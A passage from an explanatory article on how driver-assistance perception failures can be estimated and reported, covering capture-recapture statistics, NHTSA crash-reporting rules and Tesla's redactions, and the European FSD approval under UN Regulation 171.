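where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each channel and *m* is the number found by both. The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different failures, which leaves 112 that neither channel found. The overlap is small, so chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 140 to 295.

The formula assumes that both channels cover the same cars, software and period, that engineers match the records correctly, and that a failure's presence in one list does not change its chance of being in the other. The last assumption is usually wrong here. A frightening miss is likely to make the driver both take over and complain, which increases the overlap. If the overlap were 24 instead of 12, the estimate would drop to 100, and only 24 failures would appear to be missing. But if drivers don't bother to complain when the car offers to send a recording, the overlap might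 fall to six and the estimate would rise to 400.

Failures that neither channel can detect cause the worst error. Suppose there are 200 noticeable failures and another 800 that no driver notices. The lists still contain 60 and 40 failures with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 200, although the true total is 1,000. A third channel can help measure the dependence between the first two, but it does not help with failures that none of the three can detect.

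A random sample avoids this problem. The manufacturer can save encounters at times chosen in advance and pay people to label them thoroughly. If they find five misses in 10,000 encounters, the miss rate is about one in 2,000, with a 95% range of roughly one in 860 to one in 6,200. Checking how many of those misses also set off a trigger would show how often the triggers fail to detect a miss. However, rare failures are expensive to find this way, because a miss that occurs once in a million encounters would probably not appear in a sample of this size.

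### The Standing General Order

American manufacturers must routinely report only one of these signals, crashes, for Level 2 functions. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies to crashes on public roads in which a Level 2 function was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The company must report the crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deploys in any vehicle involved. The need to tow a vehicle away does not by itself make a crash reportable, although it would for an automated driving system of Level 3 or above.

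The order leaves out misses that do not lead to a crash, and crashes in which the only relevant function was emergency braking, which is not a Level 2 function. It includes crashes up to 30 seconds after the driver switched the function off, so a record marked "engaged" does not show what was controlling the car at impact.

The 2025 amendment replaced the one-day reporting deadline with a five-day one, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The five days start when a company receives notice of the crash, verified or not, which can come from the car, a customer, a lawsuit or the news. Companies also no longer have to update a report at fixed intervals when they have nothing new to add, and normally only one company reports each crash. A jump in the counts around June 2025 may therefore reflect the new rules rather than a change in the number of crashes.

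NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where it publishes the data, that the counts are not crash rates. Companies don't have to state how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. The counts also depend on how many of its crashes each company learns about. Suppose two manufacturers have equally safe cars and 100 reportable crashes each. One receives data from its cars and learns of 95 crashes, while the other relies on owners and learns of 20. The first will report nearly five times as many crashes as the second.

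Tesla's monthly crash counts are hard to interpret without the missing mileage figures. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* gives 207 reported crashes for May 2026. By September the monthly figure had risen 28% to 264, according to a count by the news site Electrek cited in UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*. Crashes per mile would have fallen by about 9% if drivers covered 40% more miles with driver assistance in September than in May, but risen by 16% if they covered 10% more.

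### Redactions

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the driver assistance function, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the narrative of what happened. An outsider would need these parts most to judge the perception system. Under the order, companies are to limit such requests to information that qualifies for protection.

Two crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, show the effect. In each, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live motorway lane, another vehicle hit it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla's filings confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged and that each car's speed was 0 mph, but all three optional parts are blacked out. The cars may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist.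 TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* notes that the drivers could also have fallen asleep or become ill, which can lead the system to stop the car. The public versions of the filings do not show whether the system made a false detection or worked as intended.

Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, killing an 82-year-old man, and that Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was engaged. This does not establish whether the perception system failed. The camera system may have missed the sign, the system may have detected it without the car stopping, or the driver may have been using a function that does not respond to stop signs.

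According to Artvoice, Tesla redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs. Journalists can partly compensate by matching a report to a police account. Electrek matched one fatal crash in Alabama by its location, month and car model, then converted the time in Tesla's filing to local time and found that it fell within the period state troopers gave. Such a match identifies the crash but does not recover the software version or the narrative.

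### Missing labels and late reports

Even the manufacturer may not be able to find all the relevant crashes in its own data. In the low-visibility investigation, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period investigated.

A company can miss crashes in its own records without intending to hide them. Suppose it searches for the labels "fog", "glare" and "dust", but only 60% of the crashes in those conditions have the right label. A search that finds nine crashes would then miss about six more. The company could estimate how many it missed by having people review a random sample of crashes without those labels.

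Reports can also arrive long after the crash. Tesla reported the fatal low-visibility crash of November 2023 seven months after it happened. The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of a crash, so the delay alone does not prove that Tesla missed it. TechRadar notes that NHTSA has opened a separate investigation into how Tesla reports crashes.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three further cases from the federal records. They probably include two Florida crashes that UA.News covered, again relaying Electrek. In one, on 31 May, a Model 3 on a motorway near Naples hit an overturned lorry and a man who had stopped to help the lorry's driver. The man and two of the Tesla's passengers died. An overturned lorry is a plausible edge case for a camera system, but the narrative and the software version are redacted,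 so the public record does not show whether the system detected it. According to UA.News, the report of the crash appeared only in the September filings, more than three months later.

In the other crash, in Naples on 30 September, a Model X left the road, hit a traffic-light pole and rolled over, killing a passenger. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* reports that Tesla learned of the crash from the car's own data and told the regulator that it had video. Police had not established the cause. The two cases suggest that, at least with Tesla, outsiders are hindered less by a lack of recordings than by the company's ability to hold detailed evidence that never becomes public.

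### UN Regulation No. 171

In Europe, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the rules for driver control assistance systems, which are Level 2 functions. It has been in force since 22 September 2024. One section covers monitoring the system in operation, and another requires the manufacturer to identify the software, which lets an authority link a failure to a specific version. The manufacturer normally has to report to the approval authority once a year. That is a long interval for software that may change several times a year, because one report can combine results from several versions.

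In the regulation's introduction, UNECE (2024) also expects drivers to monitor both the system's performance and the road.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave the best-known approval under the regulation to Tesla's FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) explains that the approval was provisional and initially valid only in the Netherlands, and that other countries, including Finland, then had to assess it for themselves. The approval also involved exemptions, because FSD did not meet all the regulation's requirements. For example, Tesla asked that the car be allowed to start manoeuvres by itself on motorways without prompting drivers to put their hands on the wheel, as long as a camera could monitor them. When drivers take their hands off the wheel, the fleet data no longer include the small steering corrections that can reveal an error.

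RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* states that the authority tested the system for more than 18 months and for now requires reports monthly instead of annually. Monthly reports make it much easier to notice when an update has made something worse. The Next Web (2026) gives the approved software version as 2026.3.6 and mentions 1.6 million kilometres of European road data and more than 400 requirements. None of these figures is a failure rate, because they do not include the number of failures.

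RDW concludes that continuous monitoring of the driver makes FSD at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to Popa. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European road-safety council ETSC asks how RDW monitors safety on the road and whether the regulation's reporting requirements apply. RDW calls the reports mandatory in its explanation, which suggests that the requirements do apply, but it does not say that the public will see the reports.

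The reporting rules may change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171*, a list of official documents, includes a July 2025 proposal from Germany and the UK to amend what manufacturers must report about performance.

### Who bears the risk

The argument for relying on fleet data is strongest for rare failures. A large fleet encounters them far sooner than test cars do, and scenario tests can recreate them only after somebody has imagined or recorded them.

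Critics object that customers then do the testing. If drivers correct 99 of every 100 dangerous misses, a manufacturer that collects 1,000 recordings of such misses with the function switched on should expect about ten crashes. Some of the people at risk never agreed to take part. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) describes a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman standing inside.

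The objection applies much more to switching the function on than to collecting data. A car can run its perception system in shadow mode while a person drives, and record the same hidden stop signs without adding any risk. Manufacturers could therefore find many of the rare perception failures before giving the software control. They would still not learn how drivers behave while supervising it, because that requires people to use the function on real roads, preferably with only a few drivers at first.

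Secrecy is harder to defend. After the crash into the house, Tesla's vice president of AI announced on social media that the car was travelling at 73 mph and that the driver had overridden the system. He may well be right, and the NTSB's preliminary account is consistent with this. But federal investigators examine only a small share of crashes, and for most of the others the manufacturer controls both the recording and the explanation.

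A regulator could check fleet data without publishing any algorithms or images. It could choose 10,000 encounters at random from the whole fleet, have independent people label them, and publish the misses for each software version and type of road. At two minutes per encounter, the labelling would take about 330 hours. If the audit found no misses, it would support a miss rate below about one in 3,300. That is precise enough to expose a false claim about stop signs, but far too weak to establish how often the system causes a fatal crash.
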